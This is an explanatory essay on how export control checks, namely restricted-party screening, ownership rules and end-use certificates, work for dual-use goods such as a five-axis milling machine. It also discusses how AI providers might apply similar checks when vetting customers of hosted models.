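# End-user and end-use checks in dual-use export control as a model for vetting AI customers

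## How a dual-use sale is checked and how access to a hosted model differs

Governments use dual-use export control law to decide which civil goods, software and technical know-how may leave a country, who may have them and for what purpose. A dual-use item has both civil uses and military or weapons uses. For example, the same milling machine can cut impellers for water pumps and parts for a uranium centrifuge. Definitions vary slightly. The definition used by BIS (the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs these controls for the US Commerce Department) includes terrorist uses alongside military ones. The European definition, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2016)616*, covers anything that could help in any way to make a nuclear weapon.

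Governments draw up control lists, which describe items by their technical characteristics. An exporter needs a licence, a permit for that particular export, to send a listed item to certain destinations. No list can name everything a weapons programme might buy, so the rules also contain catch-all controls. These require a licence even for an unlisted item if it is going to a known dangerous end user (the person who finally uses it) or is intended for a dangerous end use (what that person does with it).

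In the United States, BIS writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover nearly every commercial item of US origin, including harmless ones. In the European Union, Regulation 2021/821 requires exporters to get authorisation for every item in a common annex, and national authorities grant or refuse it, according to the summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Much of the content of the US and EU control lists originates in the Wassenaar Arrangement. According to its *About Us* page, the Arrangement's 42 member states agree on common lists of arms and dual-use goods, and each state makes its own licensing decisions.

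Under the American catch-all rule, an exporter who "knows" that an otherwise licence-free sale will serve a nuclear, chemical, biological or missile programme in certain countries must apply for a licence, according to BIS's guide for exporters. Under the EU's catch-all rule, an exporter needs a licence once the authority informs it of the danger. An exporter who discovers the danger independently must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. Member states may also act when an exporter only suspects the danger.

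### One machine tool, from order to inspection

Suppose a manufacturer in Ohio receives an order for a five-axis milling machine from a distributor abroad, who plans to resell it to a local maker of industrial pumps. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* lists five facts that determine what the manufacturer has to do: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do, such as arranging finance or freight for a missile project.

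The manufacturer first classifies the machine by finding its entry on the US control list. It can do this alone or ask BIS for a ruling, which BIS must give. Misclassifying the machine does not remove the need for a licence. eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the government's online text of the list, places a milling machine with five axes moving in coordination under entry 2B001 if it can return to the same point, from the same direction, to within 0.9 micrometres along an axis shorter than a metre. The limit is 1.4 micrometres for axes of one to four metres and 6 micrometres for longer ones. The Ohio machine achieves 0.8 micrometres on an 80-centimetre axis, so it falls under 2B001. A less precise five-axis machine would in most cases fall under a neighbouring entry, 2B201, which covers such machines on nuclear grounds almost regardless of their precision.

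Each entry lists reasons for control, here national security, nuclear proliferation and terrorism, and each reason corresponds to a column in a chart of countries. An X in that column for the distributor's country means that the manufacturer needs a licence, unless an exception applies. This example assumes an X and no exception. If the machine had not been on any list, it would have been classed as EAR99, the residual category, and the manufacturer could normally have shipped it without a licence, provided that the buyer, use and destination were not prohibited.

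Next the manufacturer screens the parties by checking the names of the distributor, the pump maker and the freight company against the government's lists of people and firms that exporters may not supply, or may supply only under licence. *Know Your Customer Resources*, a set of BIS training slides by Kawasaki, Telesco and Bolz, points exporters to a consolidated list that combines the lists from the Commerce, State and Treasury departments and changes daily.

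The buyer then provides an end-use statement, declaring in writing who will use the machine, where and for what. The US rule in eCFR's *Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser* requires an applicant to obtain one for major defence equipment going anywhere except China, which has a separate end-user statement. For most other goods, the applicant needs one only if BIS asks for it in the particular case. BIS has encouraged exporters to collect such statements more widely. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) read this as an informal suggestion, but a careful manufacturer collects a statement even when it isn't required.

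The standard form, BIS's *Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser*, has one box for a factory that will keep and use the machine and another for resale within the country. The distributor has to tick the resale box and write on a blank line what its customer will do with the machine, so someone other than the end user declares the end use. The rule also requires the signer to have the power to control how the goods are used and disposed of, which a distributor has only until it sells them.

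Throughout the sale, the manufacturer should watch for red flags, which are circumstances suggesting that the stated buyer, use or destination is false. BIS tells exporters in its "Know Your Customer" guidance that they may take the customer's word and have no general duty to "go behind" it unless they see a red flag, in which case they must ask questions. A buyer who declines routine installation is a classic red flag. BIS also flags orders from a distributor with no factory of its own for equipment that the supplier would ordinarily customise or install for the final user. BIS gives the example of chip-making equipment, and a five-axis mill is similar. Selling through a distributor also doesn't shield the seller from the law. Kawasaki and colleagues warn that if an American firm ships goods to a distributor in the United Kingdom and asks it to send them on to Iran, both firms may be liable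 for an illegal export to Iran.

The state, which until this point has only published lists and guidance, gets involved when the manufacturer applies for the licence. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a study by the US Congress's auditors, BIS and the departments of Defense, Energy and State may each review the application and recommend that BIS approve it, deny it or return it without action. Disagreements are escalated through a dispute procedure. BIS may also have an officer check the buyer before it decides. It processed about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. But in CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by a Washington think tank, 56 percent of respondents put their average wait above 180 days. The survey had only 31 substantive responses and could not separate licences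 for allied countries from licences for countries of concern. Firms with long waits also have more reason to respond. The survey is therefore weak evidence about the ordinary application, but decent evidence that some take half a year.

Once it has the licence, the manufacturer ships the machine. It prints a prescribed notice, the destination control statement, on the commercial invoice, checks that the export data filed with the government match the licence, and keeps the records. Some months later a US official may visit the pump factory to see whether the machine is there. BIS officials made such visits for 1,786 shipments of all kinds in fiscal year 2025. If the machine has gone to somebody else, it has been diverted, which means delivered or resold to a user or place, or for a use, other than the one declared. BIS considers diversion most common through big transshipment ports, partly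 because intermediaries play such a large role there.

### What changes when the product stays on the seller's servers

A hosted model is an AI model that runs on servers belonging to its provider or to a cloud company working with the provider. Customers send requests over a network and get back text, code or an action carried out by software. They never hold the weights, the very large file of numbers that training produces and the model needs to run.

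That file would be the closest equivalent to the Ohio milling machine. Someone who obtains a copy of the weights can run the model out of the developer's sight, much as a factory can run a machine after delivery. Under one of BIS's red flags, a cloud firm that helps certain foreign-owned customers train a controlled model should consider that the weights may end up abroad. BIS has since announced that it will not enforce, and plans to rescind, the AI Diffusion Rule, the January 2025 regulation that introduced this flag. Hosted access leaves the weights where they are. Whether it legally counts as an export may depend on how the law defines the term. The EU's definition, for instance, includes making software available in electronic form to people outside the Union.

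Because the provider keeps the model on its own systems, it can do two things the manufacturer cannot. It can see what customers ask for, at least where its contracts and systems allow, and it can stop serving a customer at once, even one it has already approved. The manufacturer's last good chance to refuse is before the machine ships. After that, it may learn something from a service call or a request for spare parts, but it cannot switch the machine off.

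These powers have limits. The model stays on the server, but its answers leave the provider's control much as shipped goods leave an exporter's, and nobody can recall a working piece of attack code after a customer has copied it. A request also may not reveal its purpose, since an engineer at a weapons plant and an engineer at a pump factory may use the same words to ask about machining a thin-walled rotor.

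The number of customers makes this kind of review harder for a model provider. The part of BIS that handles licensing had 218 funded positions in fiscal year 2024, by GAO's count, one more than in 2013, and those people also write regulations and negotiate with other governments. Such an office gets through around 30,000 applications a year. A model provider that enrolled 10,000 customers a day would pass that number on the fourth day. Most of those customers sign up online within minutes, with an email address and perhaps a phone number or a payment card, and many spend very little. A two-month review is tolerable for a very expensive machine, but customers would not wait that long for an account that costs a few dollars.

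Easy enrolment also makes deception easier. A buyer trying to obtain the milling machine by deceit needs a company, a plausible address, a bank account, the price of the machine and a way to move several tonnes of steel across a border, while a customer who has lost one account may need only another email address to open a second. Intermediaries add to the difficulty. A reseller, or a gateway that passes requests on to several companies' models, acts as the hosted counterpart of the distributor and gives its own customers direct access, so the provider may see the requests without knowing who wrote them.

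### Who the customer is, when nobody can list the uses

The last difference, which has drawn people who work on AI safety to export control, is that a general-purpose model has too many uses to list briefly. The machine-tool entry exempts special-purpose machines that can make only crankshafts, cutting tools, extruder worms, faceted jewellery parts or dental prostheses. The drafters could exempt these machines because their uses are few and easy to list. The same general-purpose model drafts a tenancy agreement, debugs a payroll system and answers questions about microbiology, often for the same customer in one afternoon.

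This matters for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. The method suits industries where the setting is reasonably well known. The designers of a railway signal can list what it has to do and how it might fail, then argue that the risk from each hazard is acceptable. A developer of a general-purpose model cannot list everything the model will be asked to do. It can still argue that the model is incapable of serious harm, but that argument weakens as models improve. It can argue that the model refuses dangerous requests, but then it has to show that the refusals hold up against people who try to get round them. Or it can try to limit who uses the model, or who uses its most hazardous capabilities, and argue that those users are unlikely to misuse them. A safety case that relies on this last argument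 is only as good as its checks on customers, and exporters and governments have decades of experience running such checks against buyers who are practised at deception.

AI customers are also harder to vet. In the machine-tool sale, the first two facts, what the item is and where it is going, narrow the decision considerably before anyone has to judge the buyer's character. A hosted model is the same item for every customer, and its destination is wherever the network connection appears to come from. The check therefore depends almost entirely on who the customer is and what the customer wants, as it does under catch-all controls for goods that no list covers.

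The reliability of each check in the machine-tool sale depends on what information it requires, who has that information, and what happens if the buyer lies. Classification requires only facts about the machine, which its maker has and a dishonest buyer cannot falsify. Screening requires true names, which come from the buyer, so a front company (a firm that buys in its own name for a hidden user) gets through unless it is already on a list. The end-use statement concerns an intention, which only the buyer knows. A lie there can bring prison, a fine or exclusion from US exports, but these penalties will do little to deter a signatory whom American prosecutors cannot reach. Government reviewers may have intelligence about the pump maker that the manufacturer could never get, although GAO found that BIS did not give the other departments ready access to all the information relevant to an application.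 The visiting official only has to find the machine, and if it is missing, the visit reveals the lie too late to prevent the diversion.

Like the manufacturer, a model provider initially depends on what customers tell it about their names and their work. But once they start using the model, the provider also gets a running record of use, which the manufacturer never has. If a customer signs up as a veterinary practice and spends the week probing the control software of water plants, the provider can see in its logs that this use contradicts the declaration and act the same day. It will find no such contradiction if the customer's requests fit the declared trade or are spread over a dozen accounts in different names.

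## Screening customers against lists of restricted parties

Restricted-party screening requires less judgment from the seller than any other check in a dual-use sale. Officials have already decided which people and firms are dangerous and have published most of their names, so the seller only has to notice when one appears in an order. What the seller must do after a match depends on which list the name is on.

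### What a match obliges the seller to do

The best-known American list is the Entity List, which BIS created in 1997 to deal with nuclear proliferation and has since widened. A committee of officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and, where appropriate, Treasury decides which firms go on it. Under the voting rules described in BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), a majority can add a firm, but removing one requires a unanimous vote. To add a firm, the committee needs "specific and articulable facts" giving it reasonable cause to believe the firm is acting against US security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so.

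A match on the Entity List means that the exporter needs a licence whenever the listed firm is a party to the transaction, not that the sale is illegal. For many entries, this applies to everything the EAR cover, so ordinary bearings need a licence just as a five-axis mill does. BIS (2025) describes its usual policy on such applications as a presumption of denial, but notes that exporters can always apply.

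The Denied Persons List is harsher because nobody may send the people and firms on it anything covered by the EAR. BIS has withdrawn their export privileges, usually because they broke the rules. In 2024 the agency denied export privileges to USGoBuy, a package-forwarding company, for three years over continued violations, according to *Export Enforcement*, BIS's review of that year.

Without Treasury's permission, Americans may not have any dealings, exports or otherwise, with the people and firms on its list of Specially Designated Nationals (the SDN list). They must also freeze and report any property they hold that belongs to a listed party. A seller who has taken a deposit from a listed customer therefore can't simply cancel the order and return the money.

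The Consolidated Screening List covers all three, along with smaller ones such as the Unverified List, which names buyers whom US officials could not check. A match shows which list a name is on, and the seller then has to look up what that list requires.

*Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* (2024) describes letters in which BIS warns individual companies and universities about parties that may not appear on any public list. A "supplier list" letter names foreign firms that have, for instance, been diverting sensitive goods to Russia, and the recipient has to scrutinise any order from them. A "red flag" letter warns that an existing customer may have passed goods on illegally. An "is informed" letter imposes a licence requirement on the recipient, who breaks the law by ignoring it. BIS sent more than 40 supplier-list and red-flag letters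 in 2024. A competitor that receives no letter may go on supplying the same firm in good faith.

The European Union has no close counterpart to the Entity List. Its dual-use regulation controls items and leaves dangerous buyers mostly to the catch-all rules and the national authorities. Separate sanctions regulations name restricted parties, and most of them freeze assets. Under a freeze, nobody in the Union may make money or "economic resources", which include goods, available to a listed person, directly or indirectly. The closest equivalent to the Entity List is an annex to the Russia sanctions that names firms tied to Russia's military industry, some of them in third countries. Exporters may not sell dual-use items to these firms except in narrow cases. European asset freezes also take account of control, so they may cover a company that a listed person runs through a minority stake.

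Treasury's list clearly applies to American AI providers, because selling a subscription is a transaction. It is less certain that the Entity List applies, because it restricts exports, re-exports and transfers, and hosted access may not count as any of these. A provider can still choose to refuse firms on the Entity List, and if it already screens customers against Treasury's list, it can use the same software.

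### From a name to an alert

Screening software compares the names and addresses entered in a record against the lists, so it does not check a party missing from the record. Large companies sometimes supply firms on these public lists. BIS imposed a $500,000 penalty on the chipmaker GlobalFoundries for sending $17 million worth of semiconductor wafers to a Chinese company on the Entity List.

The software then standardizes the spellings. It ignores capitalization, punctuation and endings such as "Ltd", and converts names from Chinese, Cyrillic or Arabic script into Latin letters. Most names can be converted in more than one way. The same Arabic name can come out as Mohammed, Muhammad or Mohamed, depending on the clerk and the country, so a well-designed system keeps several spellings of each name or compares the original script when it is available.

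The next step is to measure how similar two names are. A common method counts the single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one name into the other, divides that count by the length of the longer name, and subtracts the result from 1. Suppose an invented man, listed as Yusuf Karimov, signs up as Yousef Karimoff. The two spellings are four edits apart and the longer has 15 characters, including the space, so the similarity is 1 − 4/15, or 0.73. A different man called Yusuf Karimi is only two edits away from the listed name, so he scores higher, at 1 − 2/13, or 0.85.

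The software raises an alert when the match score exceeds a set threshold. A threshold of 0.8 would miss the listed man, Yousef Karimoff, and flag Mr Karimi by mistake. Standardising the spellings beforehand would make Yousef Karimoff an exact match but would not clear Mr Karimi. A person has to compare whatever else is on file, such as a date of birth, an address or a line of business, and then either dismiss the alert or stop the sale. Lowering the threshold finds more of the listed parties but gives that person more alerts to review.

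Comparing spellings doesn't catch a listed party that trades under an unrelated name. The chip-design software company Cadence, for example, sold to Central South CAD Center, which BIS identified as an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, an institution on the Entity List. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), BIS alleged that Cadence had "reason to know" who its customer was. Cadence pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case and faced combined penalties and forfeitures of $140 million. Lists include known aliases to help catch such customers, but they miss aliases that nobody has discovered yet.

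### One right alert in a thousand

Even when customers give their real names, screening is hard to do well at the scale of an online service. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 100 of which belong to listed parties, and its software flags 95 percent of the listed parties (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. These figures are invented and meant to be fairly favorable to the software.

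If 100 of a provider's 10 million accounts belong to listed parties, software that flags 95 of them and 1 percent of the other accounts produces 100,094 alerts. Of these, 99,999 are false, and only about one in 1,050 is right. If each alert took ten minutes to review, one reviewer would need nearly 17,000 hours, or roughly nine years of full-time work. That covers a single screening of the existing accounts, and a provider enrolling 10,000 people a day would get about 100 more alerts every day from new customers.

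An exporter with 2,000 customers and the same software gets about 20 false alerts, which one employee can clear in an afternoon. If listed parties are as rare among its customers as among the provider's, only about one such exporter in fifty would have a listed customer at all, and about one alert in a thousand would still be correct. That proportion depends on how rare listed parties are and on the software's error rates, while the number of customers affects only the workload. Listed parties are more common in trades that weapons programmes buy from. An exporter in such a trade, with one listed firm among its 2,000 customers, can expect about one true alert for every 20 false ones.

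Hiring enough people to review every alert would be expensive for a large provider, and closing every flagged account would shut out about 100,000 innocent customers to remove 95 listed ones. A better remedy is to check a second piece of information. Suppose that comparing dates of birth clears 99 percent of the false alerts and wrongly clears 5 percent of the true ones. That leaves about 1,000 false alerts and 90 true ones, so roughly one in twelve is right, and a small team can review them. But the comparison requires a verified date of birth, which a sign-up form that asks only for an email address doesn't supply.

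The assumed sensitivity of 95 percent also overstates how many listed parties the check would find, because it applies only to those that give their own names. If half of the 100 listed parties sign up through somebody else, the software finds at most about 48.

### Owners behind the customer

A listed firm can avoid a name match by buying through a subsidiary. Until September 2025, BIS's rules made this fairly easy. Entity List restrictions covered a listed firm's branches in the same country, because a branch is not legally distinct from the firm, but they did not cover a separately incorporated subsidiary unless BIS had listed it too. BIS had to keep publishing rules to add new subsidiaries, and it worried that listed firms would keep creating more.

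Treasury's long-standing 50 percent rule treats a company as blocked if one or more blocked persons together own half or more of it, directly or indirectly, even if the company itself is on no list. BIS's Affiliates Rule, published on 30 September 2025, applied the same test to the Entity List, to a related list of military end users, and to certain people and firms on the SDN list.

The test applies to each link in a chain of ownership in turn. In BIS's example, one listed company owns 35 percent of Company C and another listed company owns 15 percent. Their combined stake is 50 percent, so Company C falls under the restrictions, and the exporter must follow the stricter of the two owners' licence requirements. Company C owns half of Company D, so the restrictions apply to Company D as well.

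The test applies the 50 percent threshold to each link in an ownership chain without multiplying the percentages, so it can cover a company in which a listed firm has a small economic share and miss one in which the share is larger. Suppose a listed firm owns 50 percent of a holding company, which owns 50 percent of a second holding company, which owns 50 percent of a pump maker. The listed firm's economic share of the pump maker is 12.5 percent, but the restrictions apply to all three companies because every link reaches the threshold. Now suppose the listed firm owns 49 percent of the first holding company, which owns all of the second, which owns all of the pump maker. The listed firm's share of the pump maker is now 49 percent, but the test does not cover the pump maker because the first link is below the threshold. A listed firm with a 50 percent stake could therefore avoid the restrictions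 by selling a small part of it to a friend.

The BIS Affiliates Rule treats a significant minority stake held by a listed firm, or board members shared with one, as a red flag that calls for further inquiry. If an exporter knows that a listed firm owns part of a customer but can't determine the size of the stake, it must resolve that question, apply for a licence or find an exception before shipping. Liability is strict, so an exporter who ships to a listed firm's subsidiary by honest mistake has still broken the rule.

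The rule would also require exporters to research a customer's owners even when a list search found no match, because, as BIS acknowledged, the Consolidated Screening List would no longer include every firm under Entity List restrictions. Exporters may not be able to identify the owners where companies are private and registers are closed. BIS expected the burden to be modest because exporters should already be doing this research for Treasury's list. When it suspended the rule, BIS estimated that the suspension would save only 245 licence applications in a year, under 1 percent of its usual load. That figure is a poor measure of the research burden, because most of the research would not lead to an application.

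The Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended it from 10 November 2025, which Miller & Chevalier attribute to trade negotiations between the United States and China. The rule was due to return automatically a year later, but days before then BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the truce between the two governments. So as of early December 2026, an exporter can again supply an unlisted, separately incorporated subsidiary of an Entity List firm without an Entity List licence, provided that nothing else about the sale requires one. Treasury's 50 percent rule still applies to the people and firms on its list.

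### Addresses that hundreds of firms share

In 2024 BIS put addresses on the Entity List for the first time. According to BIS, the 16 addresses, in Hong Kong and Türkiye, housed hundreds of shell companies that had diverted more than $130 million worth of high-priority goods to Russia. Many such addresses belong to corporate secretarial firms, which provide a registered office to any company that pays for one.

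Listing an address catches companies that BIS doesn't know about, including any registered there later. It also restricts honest tenants because of their neighbours. Under BIS's Affiliates Rule, an unlisted company at a listed address does not pass the restrictions on to subsidiaries located elsewhere. A shell company can escape the restrictions by moving, but its owners then have to set it up again at an office that BIS hasn't noticed yet.

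An AI provider could do much the same with details that its accounts share. If it closes one account for abuse and finds the same payment card or device behind thirty others, that link is a warning sign, like the Hong Kong address. Either kind of match may be innocent, since an office or a family may share a card.

### Barring a whole region

On 4 September 2025, less than four weeks before BIS published the Affiliates Rule, the AI developer Anthropic adopted its own ownership test. It already refused to serve certain countries, including China, but according to its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), firms from those countries kept getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic therefore barred organisations whose ownership subjects them to control from unsupported regions, wherever they operate, including any that are more than 50 percent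 owned by companies based in those regions.

Anthropic's ownership threshold is slightly higher than BIS's, which starts at exactly half. If the Affiliates Rule were in force, it would cover a fifty-fifty joint venture between a listed Chinese firm and a German one. The venture would not meet Anthropic's numerical test, but Anthropic's bar also covers control, and a half-owner may well have control.

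The two rules differ much more in whom they target. BIS's rule starts from firms that a committee has named for a reason. Anthropic's applies to every company from an unsupported region, so the Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen toy maker can't use Anthropic's model, Claude, though an American exporter could sell it most ordinary goods without a licence. Anthropic argues that the law in such countries can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services whatever their staff would prefer, and that such companies could also use Claude to train competing models. Such laws could compel the toy maker as much as an arms manufacturer, but most of the firms the rule excludes have probably done nothing wrong. The rule also costs Anthropic money. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) cited an executive's estimate to the *Financial Times*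 that the change would affect revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars".

Unlike a list, a rule of this kind covers new companies immediately. If a Shenzhen parent registers a subsidiary in Singapore, the subsidiary is ineligible from that day, even if no official has noticed it. But the provider has to find out for itself who the parent is, because no government supplies that information.

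Anthropic restated the bar in its 2026 policy revision, which took effect on 12 November. The new wording excludes entities headquartered or incorporated in an unsupported region, and entities controlled or majority-owned by people or organisations there, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). Russian outlets reported this as a new ban on employees of Russian companies. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) compared the November list of supported countries with the one from May and found them identical. Meduza also reported that the rules do exclude employees of companies registered in Russia, even when they work in a supported country.

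Anthropic passes on part of the job through its *Commercial Terms*, which bind both a business customer and that customer's users to the regional policy. Like an exporter's destination notice, these terms oblige the other party but involve no checks. American law has moved towards a similar test for computing power. A BIS rule in force since 19 November 2026 depends partly on where a data centre customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

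### What identity checks establish

To apply any of these rules, a provider needs to know more about a customer than an email address. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some Claude users for identity documents. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says users may see a request when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine integrity checks, or as part of other safety and compliance measures. An individual needs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Scans, digital IDs and student cards don't count. Someone verifying an organisation also gives its legal name, address and business registration number.

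In a related step, OpenAI began requiring organisations in April 2025 to verify themselves with a government ID before using some of its models through its API. One ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. This limit is meant to stop customers who lose one account from opening another.

A document check with a selfie shows that a live person resembling the photograph had a genuine-looking document at the time of the check. It gives the provider a name and date of birth worth screening, which reduces false alerts. It doesn't show whom the person works for or who will use the account later, since someone can verify an account honestly and then give the password to someone else.

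Business verification, like the old Entity List rule, has a gap around ownership. Anthropic tells organisations to have ready details that identify the company, but these don't include a list of shareholders. The provider can use a registration number to look the company up, and in some countries the public register names its owners. Elsewhere, the provider has to rely on commercial databases, the customer's word, or signs such as where the staff log in from.

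Payment details are weaker evidence of identity but easy to collect. A card shows that a bank accepted someone as a customer and in which country it issued the card. It doesn't show that the cardholder is the user, and a prepaid card shows even less. A network address shows where a connection appears to come from, but a customer can change this with a virtual private network, a service that routes traffic through another country. Location is still useful when compared with other facts. A Portuguese passport, a Portuguese card and months of connections from Lisbon are consistent with each other, and an impostor would find it harder to produce all three than any one of them. The same comparison will sometimes make an honest customer who travels or has emigrated look suspicious.

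These checks require honest users to give up some privacy. Anthropic states that Persona, the verification company it hired, collects and holds the IDs and selfies. Anthropic says it can look at them when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal, and that nobody uses them to train models. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification* found that users still worried about what might happen to their data. According to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*, Persona also derives a template of the user's facial geometry, which counts as biometric data. Users can't replace their face if this data is stolen, as they could a stolen card. Exporters rarely have to ask for anything so personal, since most of their customers are companies.

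Honest users may also lose their accounts. In October 2026, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026), some Claude users complained that Anthropic had closed their accounts after they verified their identity with Russian documents. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reported that one of them was a paying subscriber in New Zealand and that Anthropic had not confirmed nationality as the cause. Anthropic's published criteria concern where a person is and who owns or employs them, and a passport doesn't establish either. If Anthropic closed the New Zealand account because of the passport alone, it went beyond those criteria.

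It is far from clear that this happened. The subscriber might have used Claude on a visit to Russia, or might work for a Russian firm, and people who lose an account are more likely to post about it than people who keep one. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026), some holders of Chinese passports reported losing access after verification, while others reported keeping it. These reports are hard to reconcile with a blanket ban by nationality, but they are consistent with software that treats a passport as one suspicious sign among several. Anthropic offers an appeal form, but without figures on how many appeals succeed, nobody outside the company can estimate how often it gets these cases wrong.

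### Names that nobody has listed yet

Even with better matching and better documents, a list can include only the parties its compilers know about. The Entity List committee needs facts about a particular firm and must vote to add it before the listing is published. By Miller & Chevalier's count, BIS added 143 entities in 2025 and none in the first half of 2026. Registering a company in Hong Kong takes only days, so a front company set up for a single purchase may complete it before any official learns the company's name.

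The government gives exporters some help with screening. Since 2024 BIS has automatically compared the foreign parties on every licence application with intelligence holdings, which include names that are not on any public list. A model provider does not file an application when it opens a customer's account, so ordinarily nobody makes this comparison for it.

Screening AI customers also involves a different population of wrongdoers. Export control lists mostly name organisations, such as institutes, trading firms, arms makers and their suppliers, which exist for years and leave records. Much of the misuse that worries AI developers needs only one person with a laptop. Treasury has listed some individual hackers, generally after investigators had tied them to attacks. Someone planning a first attack, or newly curious about culturing a pathogen, is on no list, can show a valid passport and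 pays with a card in their own name.

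## End-use certificates and programmes for pre-approved buyers

An end-use certificate is a customer's signed statement of what they intend to do with a product, usually with a promise not to pass it on. Exporters ask for one because a list search and a passport check don't reveal the customer's intentions.

### What the buyer signs

The American form for most goods is BIS-711, on which the distributor of the Ohio milling machine ticked the box for resale. It begins with the name and address of the "ultimate consignee", the party abroad who takes delivery. In the Ohio sale, that is the distributor. The pump maker appears on the form only if the distributor mentions it further down.

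The form has no box for the machine or the quantity, because the licence application it supports gives both. Many other countries want them on the certificate itself. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *End-User Assurances Commonly Used* (2022), a non-binding list for both military and dual-use goods, divides the possible contents into essential and optional elements. Details of the exporter and a description of the goods, with their quantity or value, are essential, while details of any intermediate consignee are optional. The quantity is useful because it can show that an order is implausible, since a small pump factory may well need one five-axis mill but is unlikely to need six.

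Next the buyer declares what will happen to the goods. BIS-711 has boxes for using the item in a factory, reselling it locally, building it into another product, re-exporting it unchanged and anything else. The buyer also describes its usual business, says how many years it has dealt with the exporter, and names any outsider who helped to fill in the form. A buyer who writes a letter instead must give the same information. BIS's *Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser Instructions* (2019) requires the buyer to say so if it doesn't know something. A distributor buying for stock can therefore say that it has no customer yet, and the licensing officer can decide whether that is good enough.

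The form ties the goods to a country rather than a particular building. It also has no line for the buyer to consent to an inspection, though such consent is optional on the Wassenaar list.

Signatories to the American statement acknowledge that BIS's acceptance of it does not authorise them to re-export the goods, even if they have declared that they intend to. The exporter must request that permission specifically in the licence application. For example, writing "for resale in Oman" on the statement does not by itself allow a distributor to ship the goods there.

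For arms, the Wassenaar Arrangement's *End User Use Controls for Exports of Military List Equipment* distinguishes two ways of wording the limit. A negative assurance rules something out, such as any transfer without the exporting government's consent, while a positive assurance confines the goods to one purpose, such as "for national military use" or integration into a named product. The positive form gives an official more grounds for finding a breach, since any other use violates it.

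The consignee signs the statement, as does the purchaser if that is a different firm. The Code of Federal Regulations requires them to send a new statement promptly if their facts or intentions change. Nobody may correct a signed form, so a mistake requires a new one. Under the Code's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 748*, the exporter certifies in a separate box that nobody has altered the form since it was signed. The ban on corrections mostly restrains the exporter, who wants the sale and might be tempted to improve a vague answer. The current text on eCFR also bars exporters from splitting one order into several applications to avoid needing a statement.

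European practice is similar but varies more. Under the EU's dual-use regulation, an exporter applying for an individual licence normally must supply an end-use statement, though national authorities can waive it. Germany's export control office, BAFA, publishes set wording for different kinds of goods and buyers. On a typical form, a private end user identifies the goods and their final destination, states their purpose, and declares that they will not be used for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. For many goods, the end user also promises not to re-export them without BAFA's approval.

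### Private promises and government paper

A private buyer signs BIS-711, and its own government may never see it. For most licences worth more than $50,000, however, a Chinese buyer must obtain a separate end-user statement from China's Ministry of Commerce, so an official there knows about the deal and American officials have someone to contact if the goods go missing. Officials can also vouch for American imports. Foreign suppliers may ask an American importer for an International Import Certificate, and later for a Delivery Verification Certificate, which foreign governments use as assurance that strategic goods were not diverted in transit, according to BIS.

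An end-use certificate from a government is more reliable than one from a company only if the government is honest. A ministry that wants a machine for its missile programme will falsely certify that the machine is for pumps.

Official end-use certificates can also be forged. In 2000 a United Nations monitoring body reported that arms dealers had used forged Togolese certificates to buy Bulgarian weapons for UNITA, an Angolan rebel movement under an arms embargo. That case concerned weapons, for which exporting states generally want a certificate from the buyer's government. An exporting state can detect such a forgery by sending a copy to the ministry named on it and asking whether it is genuine.

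A front company seldom needs to forge a private end-use certificate. It can sign a genuine one, on its own letterhead and in its director's real name, and lie only about the end use. No ministry can confirm or deny such a certificate. Miller & Chevalier found falsified end-user statements in recent BIS enforcement cases, along with front companies and ownership structures designed to hide the final recipient.

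### What a signature is good for

A signed end-use certificate has legal effects, even though BIS does not verify it by accepting it. The EAR forbid false statements to BIS, including those made through someone else, so a foreign buyer who lies to the manufacturer can break American law without ever writing to an American official. Prosecutors may find that easier to prove than a conspiracy to arm a foreign state, because they need the form, the signature and evidence that the signer knew the statement was false. The signer also certifies that they know of no additional facts inconsistent with the statement, according to the wording reproduced in Shipping Solutions' *Form BIS-711*, which makes a half-truth harder to defend.

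The certificate also moves some of the risk from the seller to the buyer. A plausible signed statement, with no red flags, is good evidence that the exporter lacked the knowledge that triggers the catch-all rule. It is no defence where liability is strict, as with an unlicensed shipment to a firm on the Entity List. The certificate can also count against the exporter. If a sales engineer has read that the machine is for water pumps and then discusses rotor tubes with the buyer, the certificate on file shows that he had been told of a different use. When customers may resell or re-export, Kawasaki and colleagues advise exporters to request an end-use certification and keep copies of all documents and communications.

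Those copies record what the buyer claimed, so an official who later visits the factory knows which machine should be there and what it should be making. Without the certificate, a buyer caught using the mill for something else could say they had always planned to.

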